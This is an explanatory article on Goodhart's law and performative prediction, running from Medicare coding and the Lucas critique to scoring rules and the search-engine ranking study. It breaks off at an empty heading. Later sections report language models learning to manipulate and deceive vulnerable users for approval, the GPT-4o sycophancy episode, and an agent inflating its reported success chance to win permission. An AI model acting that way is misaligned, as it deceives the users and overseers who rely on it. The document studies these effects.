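# Goodhart's law in machine-learning predictions that change the people they predict

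## Goodhart's law and predictions that act on people

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to control something. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 about the money supply. The same can happen to machine-learning predictions about people. Hospitals, lenders, insurers and governments use such predictions to decide whom to treat, lend to, pay for or select, so anyone who stands to gain or lose from a prediction has a reason to change its inputs. The data that made the prediction look reliable often date from before anyone had that reason.

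American health insurance offers an example. Medicare, the public programme for older and disabled people, lets members get their cover from a private insurer through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer for each member, and pays more for members who are likely to cost more, a practice called risk adjustment. It uses a risk score, an index of a person's predicted spending where 1.0 is the national average, according to MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. The score depends on demographics and diagnoses. The government takes the diagnoses from records of care that the insurers themselves submit, as MedPAC (2026) explains in a comment letter on the payment rules.

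Suppose that in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, patients with a certain heart diagnosis on record cost $4,000 a year more than similar patients without it. A formula that adds $4,000 for the diagnosis then predicts cost well. An insurer paid by this formula receives an extra $400,000 for 100 such members, which covers their extra care. But the insurer now has a reason to look for more members with the disease. It searches medical charts and finds 50 with a mild form that no doctor had recorded, each of whom costs only $1,000 extra. The insurer now receives $600,000 for $450,000 of extra care. Although every diagnosis is truthful, the average extra cost per diagnosis has fallen to $3,000, while the government still pays $4,000.

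Fraud has the same effect on payments. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) lists both fuller documentation and fraudulent diagnoses among the reasons why private plans record more illness, and adds that the available data are often not enough to separate the causes. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, cites a MedPAC estimate of $76 billion in extra payments for 2026, $28 billion of it due to coding.

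### What a predictor is, and how people grade it

The payment formula is a predictor, a model that uses recorded facts about a person to estimate an outcome. These facts, such as age or a diagnosis code, are its features. Here the outcome is next year's spending. For another predictor, it might be death within a year or a missed loan payment. The predictor's output for one person is its score.

Developers build a predictor from training data, which are past records of people whose features and outcomes are both known. They adjust the model's internal numbers until its estimates come close to the recorded outcomes. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, repeat a standard definition, by which a program learns from experience if its performance at some task, on a chosen measure, improves with that experience. Whoever chooses the measure has to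 decide, for example, whether one large mistake is worse than several small ones.

An accuracy metric is a number used to grade a predictor. A common one for spending predictions is squared error, which is the squared gap between each person's predicted and actual spending, averaged over everyone. Squaring makes large misses count for much more than small ones.

Two other metrics matter for events that either happen or do not. One is discrimination, usually reported as the AUC, which is the chance that a random person who had the outcome got a higher score than a random person who did not. Suppose two of five patients died within the year, with scores of 0.8 and 0.3, and the three who lived had scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who lived, and the patient who died had the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random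 scores would give 0.5 on average.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If 100 people each have a predicted risk of 20 per cent, about 20 of them should have the outcome. A predictor can have a good AUC and poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving every score keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, but the probabilities become far too low. Giving everyone the average risk makes calibration perfect overall, but the predictions don't distinguish between patients.

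All of these metrics measure how well a predictor did on past records. They hold for new people only to the extent that those people, and the methods used to record their data, resemble the earlier people and methods.

### Where the law came from

Goodhart met the problem as an economist at the Bank of England. Around 1970 the Bank asked him to find out how predictable the demand for money was, meaning how much money people and firms would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. In *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalls that the relationship looked quite stable. Other economists at the Bank agreed. Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974) quotes an earlier paper that judged such equations accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy".

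The Bank then acted on the finding. If the demand for money was stable and responded to interest rates, the authorities could control the money supply through interest rates alone and drop their direct limits on bank lending. They announced the new approach in a document published in May 1971. *Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014) describes in detail how that document was written. Lending and broad money (a measure that includes interest-bearing bank deposits) then grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than the equation predicted, so it had failed within a couple of years of being estimated. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the failure to the change of regime, under which banks were free to compete and offered such good rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money.

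One failed equation proves little, particularly in years that also brought an oil shock and a property boom, but Goodhart saw a pattern across countries. Money-demand equations became unreliable in most of the developed world, and the worst failures almost always involved the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its guide. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he offered, as a joke, the law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In the 1997 memoir he remembers a blunter version, in which the regularity "will collapse", but the version with "tend" is better known and easier to defend.

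Part of the pattern may be due to how the measures were chosen. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a repost of what appears to be Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, notes that each country tended to choose the measure with the most stable record up to that date. The best performer among several noisy candidates owes part of its record to luck, so its later performance will tend to be worse even if nobody changes their behaviour. This effect would bring the chosen measure back to the level of the others, but it would not make it the worst of them. The entry itself calls the law a "throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

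The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar view independently, and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives him priority. The usual source is Campbell's *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he had presented in Hungary in May 1974. Campbell states two laws, reprinted in Campbell (2011). The more people use a social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to distort the processes it should monitor. Goodhart does not make the second claim, that the activity being measured suffers as well as the number.

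In Campbell's police example, judging officers by the share of crimes they solved damaged both the statistic and the administration of justice. Some officers failed to record complaints, and some offered burglars lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries. One researcher believed that some burglars confessed to burglaries they had not committed. In Texarkana, a school programme paid contractors according to each pupil's gain in test scores, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators of school achievement under ordinary teaching, but that they lose this value when the scores become the aim of the teaching. He called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal" and claimed only that the laws held for "at least" the United States, though he found similar stories about Soviet factories.

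The best-known wording came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, traces it to a passage on examination results in Strathern (1997), *‘Improving ratings’*, an article about the auditing of British universities. The sentence claims too much, because taken literally it rules out any target that works. It omits Goodhart's "tend to" and Campbell's idea that the damage grows as the measure is used more.

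### Why a correct model can still fail

The economist Robert Lucas supplied a theory of why the relationship breaks, which none of these three formulations contains. His argument, now known as the Lucas critique, is set out in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). The standard practice at the time was to estimate a model of the economy from past data and use it to predict the effects of a new policy. This works only if the model's parameters stay the same when the policy changes. But the parameters summarise how people decide what to buy, make and invest, and those decisions depend partly on what people expect the government to do. A new policy changes their expectations, which changes their behaviour and therefore the parameters.

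One of Lucas's examples concerns inflation and output. Leaving out some detail, his equation is

output = normal output + k × (inflation − expected inflation),

where k is a positive constant. Sellers who see their own prices rise by more than they expected take part of the rise for real demand, and produce more. Suppose people have long expected inflation of 2 per cent. In years when it happens to reach 4 per cent, output is above normal by 2k, and an economist who plots the data finds a dependable trade-off between inflation and output. Now the government aims for 4 per cent every year in order to have the extra output. People come to expect 4 per cent, the bracket falls to zero, and output goes back to normal.

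The economist in this example was right about the past. Lucas's objection is that the policy changes what is true, so even a model that was correct before the policy could fail after it, and more data from the old regime would not help. He grants that the models of his time forecast well over short periods, but denies that this success is evidence that they can guide the choice of a policy. Someone who deploys a predictor because it has a high AUC on historical records makes a similar inference from past accuracy. The inference may be harmless if nobody reacts to the score, but the AUC cannot show whether anybody will.

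The critique is narrower than Goodhart's law in one way. *Goodhart's law* points out that the critique concerns the behaviour of the people whom the authorities try to control, whereas authorities that have set a target also want to look successful. They may change their own conduct, or ignore it when others manipulate the figures.

### Two measures that pressure can spoil

Discussions of Goodhart's law in machine learning often don't distinguish between the score, which measures a person, and the accuracy metric, which measures the model.

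In the insurance example, the score becomes wrong because a member with mild heart disease now has the score of someone with a serious case. This error may or may not show up in the accuracy metric. If insurers' coding raised every member's score by a tenth, the government would overpay for everyone, but discrimination would not change because the members would stay in the same order.

The metric can also be misleading when the scores are good. Suppose a hospital uses a predictor of death within a year, and its doctors give extra care to the patients with the highest scores. If many of these patients survive, the predictor will look poor when its scores are compared with the deaths a year later, although each score may have been a fair estimate of the patient's risk without the extra care.

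Third, the metric may overstate how well the model predicts from the start. Thomas and Uminsky describe a study by Mullainathan and Obermeyer of which facts in a medical record best predict a later stroke. The strongest predictors included accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy, none of which makes sense as a cause of stroke. The data contained billing codes for stroke, which a person gets only by having access to care, going to a doctor and receiving the right tests. The model had largely found people who use a lot of health care. Testing it on more records of the same kind would not expose the error, because those records would use the same codes as the outcome.

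Thomas and Uminsky argue that machine learning is especially prone to Goodhart's law because training a model turns a measure into a target. This describes training accurately, but it doesn't establish how much harm to expect. Reducing error on good training data usually does improve predictions for similar people. The danger comes from differences between the measure and what its user cares about, and from how people respond once the scores have consequences.

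### How a prediction gets into its own data

People can change the features that a model uses to score them. A borrower who knows that lenders count open credit cards may close two of them before applying for a loan. Whether this makes the score less accurate depends on whether the borrower's risk of default changes too. A borrower who pays off debts to look safer also becomes less likely to default.

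Decisions based on the score can change the outcome, as in the hospital where extra care keeps high-scoring patients alive. The patients don't have to do anything or even know about the score. Such decisions can also make a prediction come true, if doctors withhold treatment from someone with a poor predicted chance of survival and the patient dies without it.

When developers refit a predictor, the new training set can also include records altered by the old predictor's use. In the insurance example, refitting the formula on the insurer's own 150 members would cut the payment for the heart diagnosis from $4,000 to $3,000, and payments would again match costs on average. But an insurer that had recorded only the serious cases would now receive $3,000 for patients who cost $4,000, and would have to search its charts as hard as its rival to break even. The real formula avoids this because the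 government fits it to patients in traditional Medicare. The drawback, as KFF explains, is that payments to the private plans are higher than their members' expected costs.

### Goal and proxy

The notation in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) helps to keep these cases apart. G is the goal, which is what the user of a measure wants, and M is the proxy, the measure used in its place. Both assign a number to every possible state of affairs. The user cannot observe G, so they act on M, for instance by accepting every case in which M reaches some threshold c. A Goodhart effect occurs when acting on M makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse.

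For the score, G might be a member's true need for care and M the risk score. For the model, G might be better decisions about patients and M the AUC. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants:

- Regressional: choosing cases with a high M also chooses cases where the noise in M happens to be high.
- Extremal: selection reaches a region where the old relation between M and G no longer holds.
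- Causal: the user of M intervenes, and the intervention breaks the link between M and G.
- Adversarial: someone with other aims breaks the link.

The regressional and extremal variants arise from selection alone, so they would appear even if every patient and borrower were unaware of the predictor. A disappointing result after deployment is therefore not in itself evidence of gaming. The causal and adversarial variants require someone to act, and they differ in who that is. In practice the four often occur together, and Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell first described. Goodhart's own case involves two of the variants, because the Bank of England changed the rules and the commercial banks then responded in pursuit of their own aims.

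## Performative prediction and the incentive to make people predictable

Manheim and Garrabrant's variants describe how a proxy diverges from a goal, while the theory of performative prediction starts from the data a predictor receives once people are using it. A prediction is performative if making it, or acting on it, changes the outcome it concerns. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, brought the idea into machine learning. In one of its examples, a bank estimates that an applicant is risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. A predictor can therefore do well on accuracy metrics by making people easier to describe, as well as by describing them correctly.

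### Forecasts that come true after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy, because a forecast published with enough authority would change what people did and so become wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, also called *Performative Prediction*, recounts the replies from 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, pointed out that a forecaster who knows how people will respond can look for a forecast that remains true after they respond. For a quantity between 0 and 1, such a forecast always exists if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. A forecast of 0 cannot be too high and a forecast of 1 cannot be too low, so some forecast from 0 to 1 must equal the outcome it leads to.

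Suppose a lender announces the same default probability p for all its borrowers and charges interest to match. The share who then default is

q = 0.3 + 0.6p.

Even if the lender announced no risk, 30 per cent of borrowers would default. The term 0.6p is the effect of the interest rate. An announcement of 0.5 is too low, because it leads to a default rate of 60 per cent. An announcement of 0.75 leads to a default rate of 75 per cent, and it is the only announcement that matches the resulting default rate.

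### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues extend this reasoning from a single forecast to a predictor with many internal numbers, or parameters, written θ. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the population of features and outcomes that results from using the predictor with parameters θ. In the lender's case, θ is just p, and D(p) is a population in which a share 0.3 + 0.6p defaults. The map assumes that the population depends only on the current model, not on earlier ones. This is a strong simplification for borrowers, because a default can stay on their records for years.

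Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, meaning the error that the model makes on a person z. The performative risk is the average loss on the population that the model itself produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over people z drawn from D(θ).

In ordinary machine learning, the population is fixed and only the loss depends on θ. In performative prediction, the population also depends on θ, so a model can be best in two senses.

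A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the population that the stable model produces. Retraining on data collected while it is in use would give the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss measured on the population that the model itself would produce.

A developer can check for stability by collecting current data, retraining and seeing whether the model changes. To check for optimality, the developer would have to know how people would respond to models that nobody has deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable model always support keeping it, even if another model would have a lower loss once deployed.

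### When retraining settles down

Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining periodically. Suppose the lender starts with records from a period when it announced no risk and 30 per cent of borrowers defaulted. The forecast with the lowest squared error on those records is 0.30, so the lender announces 0.30, and 48 per cent default. It retrains and announces 0.48, and 58.8 per cent default. The next announcement is 0.588, and later ones keep rising towards the stable point, 0.75.

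Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

The three constants have the following meanings.

- ε is the sensitivity of the population to the model. If the parameters change by some distance, the population may change by at most ε times that distance. The theorem measures the change in the population by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. When the lender raises its announcement by 0.1, another 6 borrowers in 100 default, so ε is 0.6.
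- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, or how sharply it curves upwards around its lowest point. With a large γ the data pin down the best parameters firmly, and a small shift in the data moves them only a little. For squared error, (y − p)², where y is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, γ is 2.
- β is the smoothness of the loss, which limits how much its slope can change when the data change. The slope of the squared error with respect to p is −2(y − p). It changes by 2 when y goes from 0 to 1, so β is 2.

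For the lender, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.6, so the condition holds. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.6 here. The distance falls from 0.45 to 0.27 and then to 0.162, and it is below 0.003 ten rounds after the first announcement.

Retraining can fail if the condition does not hold. Suppose 1,000 drivers leave a concert when the main road is partly blocked. A side road takes 20 minutes when it is empty and one minute more for every 20 cars. A navigation service forecasts the time on the side road. All 1,000 drivers take it if the forecast is 20 minutes, none do if it is 70, and the number falls linearly in between. The actual time is then 90 minutes minus the forecast. If the service forecasts 20 minutes, everyone takes the side road and the trip takes 70. If it then updates its forecast to 70, nobody takes the side road and the time drops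 back to 20. Retraining alternates between these two forecasts forever, although a forecast of 45 minutes would send 500 cars and be correct. In this example ε is 1, which is equal to γ/β.

Perdomo and colleagues show that the other assumptions also matter. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, retraining can fail no matter how weakly people respond. A neural network's loss is usually not convex in its parameters, so the theorem does not apply to most large modern models. Developers also rarely know ε, because they would have to measure how people respond when the model changes.

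### Accuracy can reward steering

The lender's stable announcement is honest, but it is not the one with the lowest error. When the lender announces p, each borrower who defaults contributes a squared error of (1 − p)² and each borrower who repays contributes p². The average is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which comes to 0.3 − 0.2p² after substituting for q. At the stable point it is 0.1875. It keeps falling as p rises, and reaches its minimum of 0.10 at p = 1. By announcing that everyone will default, the lender drives the default rate to 90 per cent and nearly halves its error.

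The average error also equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the borrowers are and (p − q)² measures how far the announcement is from the truth. When the lender moves from 0.75 to 1, the second term rises from 0 to 0.01, because the announcement is ten percentage points too high. But the first term falls from 0.1875 to 0.09, because a population in which nine in ten default is easier to predict than one in which three in four do.

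If fewer borrowers would default to begin with, the same metric favours the opposite policy. Suppose the default rate is q = 0.1 + 0.6p, where p is the announced probability of default. The stable announcement is now 0.25, but the most accurate one by this metric is 0, even though 10 per cent of borrowers would still default.

| Default rate | Announcement | Borrowers who default | Squared error |
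|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.3 + 0.6p | 0.75 (stable) | 75% | 0.1875 |
| q = 0.3 + 0.6p | 1 (optimal) | 90% | 0.10 |
| q = 0.1 + 0.6p | 0.25 (stable) | 25% | 0.1875 |
| q = 0.1 + 0.6p | 0 (optimal) | 10% | 0.10 |

The optimal announcement is false in both markets. It drives borrowers into default in one and prevents defaults in the other, but the squared error is 0.10 in both because it depends on how predictable the borrowers are, not on how they fare.

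The effect can also widen differences between groups. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a feature divides people into two groups with different rates of an outcome. Suppose the rates would be 70 and 30 per cent if nobody made predictions, and that any gap between the predictions for the two groups adds a fifth of its size to the real gap. The stable predictor gives 75 and 25 per cent, which match the actual rates. The most accurate predictor exaggerates the difference, giving about 83 and 17 per cent, and this widens the actual rates to about 77 and 23 per cent.

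Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models are close together when people respond weakly. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. This bound is reassuring only if ε is small. For the lender, the bound is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the actual distance is 0.25.

Retraining alone will not lead a developer to the steering announcement of 1. At the stable point, the default rate in the records is 75 per cent, and on those records announcing 1 would have an error of 0.25, compared with 0.1875 for the stable announcement. Announcing 1 does better only after borrowers have responded to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call improvement on current data "learning" and improvement from changing people's behaviour, and so the data, "steering". A company can find the gains from steering by modelling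 how people respond, or by testing different predictors on live users and keeping the one that does best. Many digital platforms routinely run such experiments.

### Paying for honest predictions

Squared error belongs to a family of grading methods called strictly proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting their true belief. This guarantee depends on the report not influencing the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues ask whether another rule in the family would restore the incentive to be honest. They call a report honest if it matches the forecaster's belief about what will happen once the report is out, as the lender's 0.75 does.

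No such rule works in general. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are provably situations with exactly one honest report in which a different report has a higher expected score. If people's response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring report is almost never honest, unless it lies at the edge of the scale. In a simulation with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses, the best-scoring report under a quadratic rule was, on average, a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

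With only two possible outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but its rewards for accuracy become absurdly uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues describe paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. They prove that any rule that keeps the error very small has this defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

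A more practical remedy is to change how the forecaster searches for the best forecast. Training can treat the outcome as fixed while it adjusts the forecast, then repeat this with the new outcome, as ordinary retraining does. Any forecast this process settles on is honest.

An honest forecast can still be a bad one to make. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run seems likely, and only forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would match the resulting chance of a run. Their equation implies that retraining from any starting forecast below 60 per cent leads to 10 per cent, and from any above it to 90 per cent. The expected squared error is 0.09 in both cases, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could not tell that the bank would probably survive if the forecast were 10 per cent and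 fail if it were 90 per cent. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) takes up the same worry in general terms. It shows how to find predictors that shape the data yet make predictions computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, and then asks whether such predictors are valuable.

A related problem arises when someone chooses among several actions by asking a forecaster what would happen under each. The forecaster can make an action look worse than it is without being proved wrong, because if nobody takes the action, the forecast is never tested. Earlier work had proved that a decision-maker who relies on such forecasts cannot always get the best action. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that using several predictors in zero-sum competition can remove this limitation. One predictor's gain is another's loss, so they cannot all benefit from an outcome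 that is easy to forecast.

A forecaster may also have a stake in the decision based on its forecast. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an agent, such as an AI system, that reports its chance of success and is rewarded both for accuracy and for getting permission to act. Suppose the overseer wants to approve only agents with at least a 60 per cent chance of success. Under squared error, an agent that reports r when the true chance is p loses an average of (p − r)² compared with reporting truthfully. If permission is worth 0.04 in the same units, an agent with a true chance of 0.6 breaks even by reporting 0.8 to get permission, while an agent with a lower chance would lose more than it gained. An overseer who requires a report of at least 0.8 therefore approves exactly the right agents, even though those with a true chance below 0.8 exaggerate. To set this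 threshold, the overseer has to know how much permission is worth to the agent, which may be hard to find out.

### How far a company can steer

The lender's gain from steering depends on how strongly borrowers respond. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner propose a measure of this influence in *Performative Power* (2022). For each action that a company could take, such as deploying a different predictor, one works out how much each person's data would change and averages over everyone. The company's performative power is the largest average that any available action would produce:

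P = max over actions f of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u),

where z(u) is the data of person u as things stand and z_f(u) is the data of the same person after action f. A lender that now announces 0.75 could announce 0 instead and cut the default rate from 75 to 30 per cent. If nobody's behaviour runs against the trend, this changes the outcome for 45 per cent of borrowers, so P is 0.45.

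Hardt and colleagues prove that if a company trains on existing data in the usual way, its performative risk is at most 4LP above the lowest possible, where L again measures how strongly the loss depends on the data. A company with little power can therefore gain little by steering people. If L is 1 and P is 0.01, steering can reduce the average loss by at most 0.04.

Competition reduces this power. In one of their models, many companies divide the population evenly, and as the number of companies grows, each one's best choice approaches a stable model. If the companies collude, they regain a monopolist's power and choose the optimal model. In the market where 30 per cent of borrowers would default anyway, competition would thus spare borrowers the announcement that ruins most of them. In the market with the lower default rate, borrowers would do better under the monopolist, because its false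 announcement of 0 keeps defaults at 10 per cent instead of 25. In another model, people alter their own features to win acceptance. Power is greatest there when a single company can tailor decisions to each person, and two companies with interchangeable services can end up with none. The result for two companies assumes that people always choose the better offer, which real customers often don't.

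Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured performative power on a real platform in *An engine not a camera* (2024). They built a browser extension that rearranged search results at random, and recorded about 57,000 searches by more than 80 people over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42 per cent on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When advertisements or shopping boxes also appeared, the loss was 66 per cent. The effects on Bing were larger, but less certain because participants used it less. The study concerns a European antitrust case in which the Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own shopping service. It also bears on prediction, because a search engine that ranks results by their predicted clicks partly causes those clicks, which makes its predictions look more accurate.

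### Incentives that a training method can reveal

A learning algorithm can steer people without anyone intending it to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that can change their own future data. The paper calls an incentive to steer "present" if steering would improve performance, and "revealed" if the training method can pick it up. An incentive that is present but hidden does no harm until a change in the training method reveals it.

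Their simplest test asks a learner to predict two random numbers in every round. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But a prediction above 0.5 for one number removes all variation in the other number in the next round, so a learner can accept a larger error now in exchange for a smaller one later. Learners almost never did this under ordinary training, which reduces only the current error. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often began to make this trade, even though the error measure was the same. Those that had made their own data easier to predict performed better when the best learners were chosen for copying.

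A second test used a single learner, with no copying of the best learners from a population. One action lowered the reward in the present round but brought a larger reward in the next, and the researchers set the learner to maximise only the present round's reward. A standard algorithm called Q-learning still kept choosing that action in three of five runs. The learner tended to repeat itself, so it usually took the action just after having taken it before, when the reward from the earlier round arrived. Its estimate of the action's value therefore included a reward that its own earlier choice had produced.

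Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Seeing an article increased users' interest in similar ones, and users came back less often if the top article did not appeal to them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60 per cent, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit the chance to change users' interests. The simulation shows that the choice of training method can determine whether a recommender steers its users, but not how changeable real readers are, because the researchers built the users' changeability into it. A company that keeps whichever version of its recommender did best in live use selects in a way similar to population-based training, though the experiments did not include a real service.

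The attempted remedy was to rotate the learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

### Models trained on approval

Developers often train chatbots to give answers that people approve of. In one common method, they fit a predictor to past human ratings and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get a higher predicted rating. They may also use feedback from ordinary users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. Approval is a proxy for the goal, which is an answer that is good for the user. The chatbot can gain approval by giving better answers, but also by misleading people or changing what they like. Krueger and colleagues warned in 2020 that a system trained on human feedback might improve its results by changing people's preferences to make them easier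 to satisfy.

Williams and Carroll tested this danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training language models on feedback from simulated users in settings that imitated practical use. The models reliably learned extreme ways to get good feedback, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, so a test on typical users would have found little wrong. Because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, the experiment shows that models can learn to exploit vulnerable users, but not how common such vulnerability is among real people.

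On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

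OpenAI's explanation resembles the laboratory result. The company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a summary posted on a forum for AI developers, adds that the changes included a new training signal based on user feedback, which probably made the flattery worse. Although the model had got worse, it did well on the measures that OpenAI relied on, which were offline evaluations and limited trials with users. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave their doubts too little weight.

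The update combined several changes, so the episode does not isolate the effect of user feedback. OpenAI also did not report whether the model changed its users' opinions or tastes. The case better supports the claim that training on user approval can favor pleasing answers over useful ones than the claim that a chatbot has made people more predictable.

### Performative effects that are not Goodhart effects

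Goodhart's law and performative prediction overlap, but neither is a special case of the other. The regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law arise from selection alone, without performativity. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues argue in the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that performative prediction is more than Goodhart's law under a new name. They cite drivers who follow a navigation service. When many of them take the recommended road and jam it, the forecast fails even though none of them tried to manipulate it.

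This argument rules out only the adversarial variant, because causal Goodhart doesn't require manipulation either. The 45-minute forecast for the side road is a better example. It is performative because it changes where 500 people drive, but it still comes true, so drivers can rely on it. The 20-minute forecast influences drivers just as strongly, but it breaks the link between the forecast and the travel time.

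In other cases, acting on a prediction makes it less accurate without harming the goal, as when the hospital's extra care keeps high-scoring patients alive. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. Krueger and colleagues make the same point about a system that warns drivers of collisions, which would be useless if all its warnings came true. A school district that judged its predictor only by its later accuracy might discard it because the extra help had worked. The opposite happens with the lender that announces certain default, whose predictions become more accurate while its borrowers are ruined.

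*When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review by Fybish and Susnjak (2025), describes a dispute about what developers should do when predictions change the outcomes they predict. One view is that developers can use these effects to bring about better outcomes. The other is that they should model people's responses and adjust the predictor to counteract the effects. The review summarises the work of the philosopher Donal Khosrowi, who finds neither view satisfactory. Developers who steer towards outcomes they consider good may make their predictions less credible, since users can no longer tell a forecast from an attempt to influence them. Developers who cancel out every effect may give up real benefits, such as help that would have enabled some pupils to graduate.

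## Regressional and extremal Goodhart: errors that appear when people are selected by score

Unlike performative effects, regressional and extremal Goodhart need only selection, and nobody has to respond to a prediction. Some of the people with the highest scores got them partly by luck (regressional), and others are too unlike the people in the training data for the same relation between score and outcome to hold (extremal).

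### Why the highest scores are too high

Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional variant as

M = G + noise,

where the noise follows a normal distribution and has nothing to do with G. Let G be a patient's need for care and M a measure of it taken from last year's records. If the noise averages zero, M is right on average across all patients. Among patients with a high M it is too high on average, because a patient can reach a high M through great need or through a large positive error, and most have some of both.

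If G is also normal, with mean μ, the expected goal for a person with score m is

E[G | M = m] = μ + k(m − μ), where k = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)).

Here k is the slope of the line that best predicts G from M. It equals the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Because the noise is independent of G, the covariance is Var(G), and the variance of M is Var(G) plus the variance of the noise. If need and noise vary equally, k is 1/2, and a score 3 points above the mean implies a need 1.5 points above the mean. Need and noise are equally likely to account for the 3 points, so on average each accounts for half.

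Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, but users can adjust their expectations to account for it. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), which introduced the four variants, points out that a user who knows how the proxy and goal are related can calculate the expected value of the goal for each score. A predictor fitted to the outcome by squared error does much of this automatically, since its estimates are already pulled towards the mean.

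Shrinking every score by the same factor k doesn't change the ranking, so the user still picks the same people. The ranking changes only if some records are more reliable than others. Suppose one patient has a score of 3 and a k of 0.5, which gives an expected need of 1.5. Another has a score of 2, but a longer medical history has cut the variance of the noise to a quarter of the variance of need, so k is 0.8. The second patient's expected need is 1.6, so that patient should rank higher.

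Accuracy metrics are noisy too. Suppose a developer compares ten models that all have a true AUC of 0.75, on a sample small enough to give each measured AUC a standard error of 0.02. The best of the ten will have a measured AUC of about 0.78, which will drop to about 0.75 on new records. Garrabrant's remedy is a second proxy with independent error. Developers get one by setting aside test data that they don't use to choose the model.

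### Patients who improve without help

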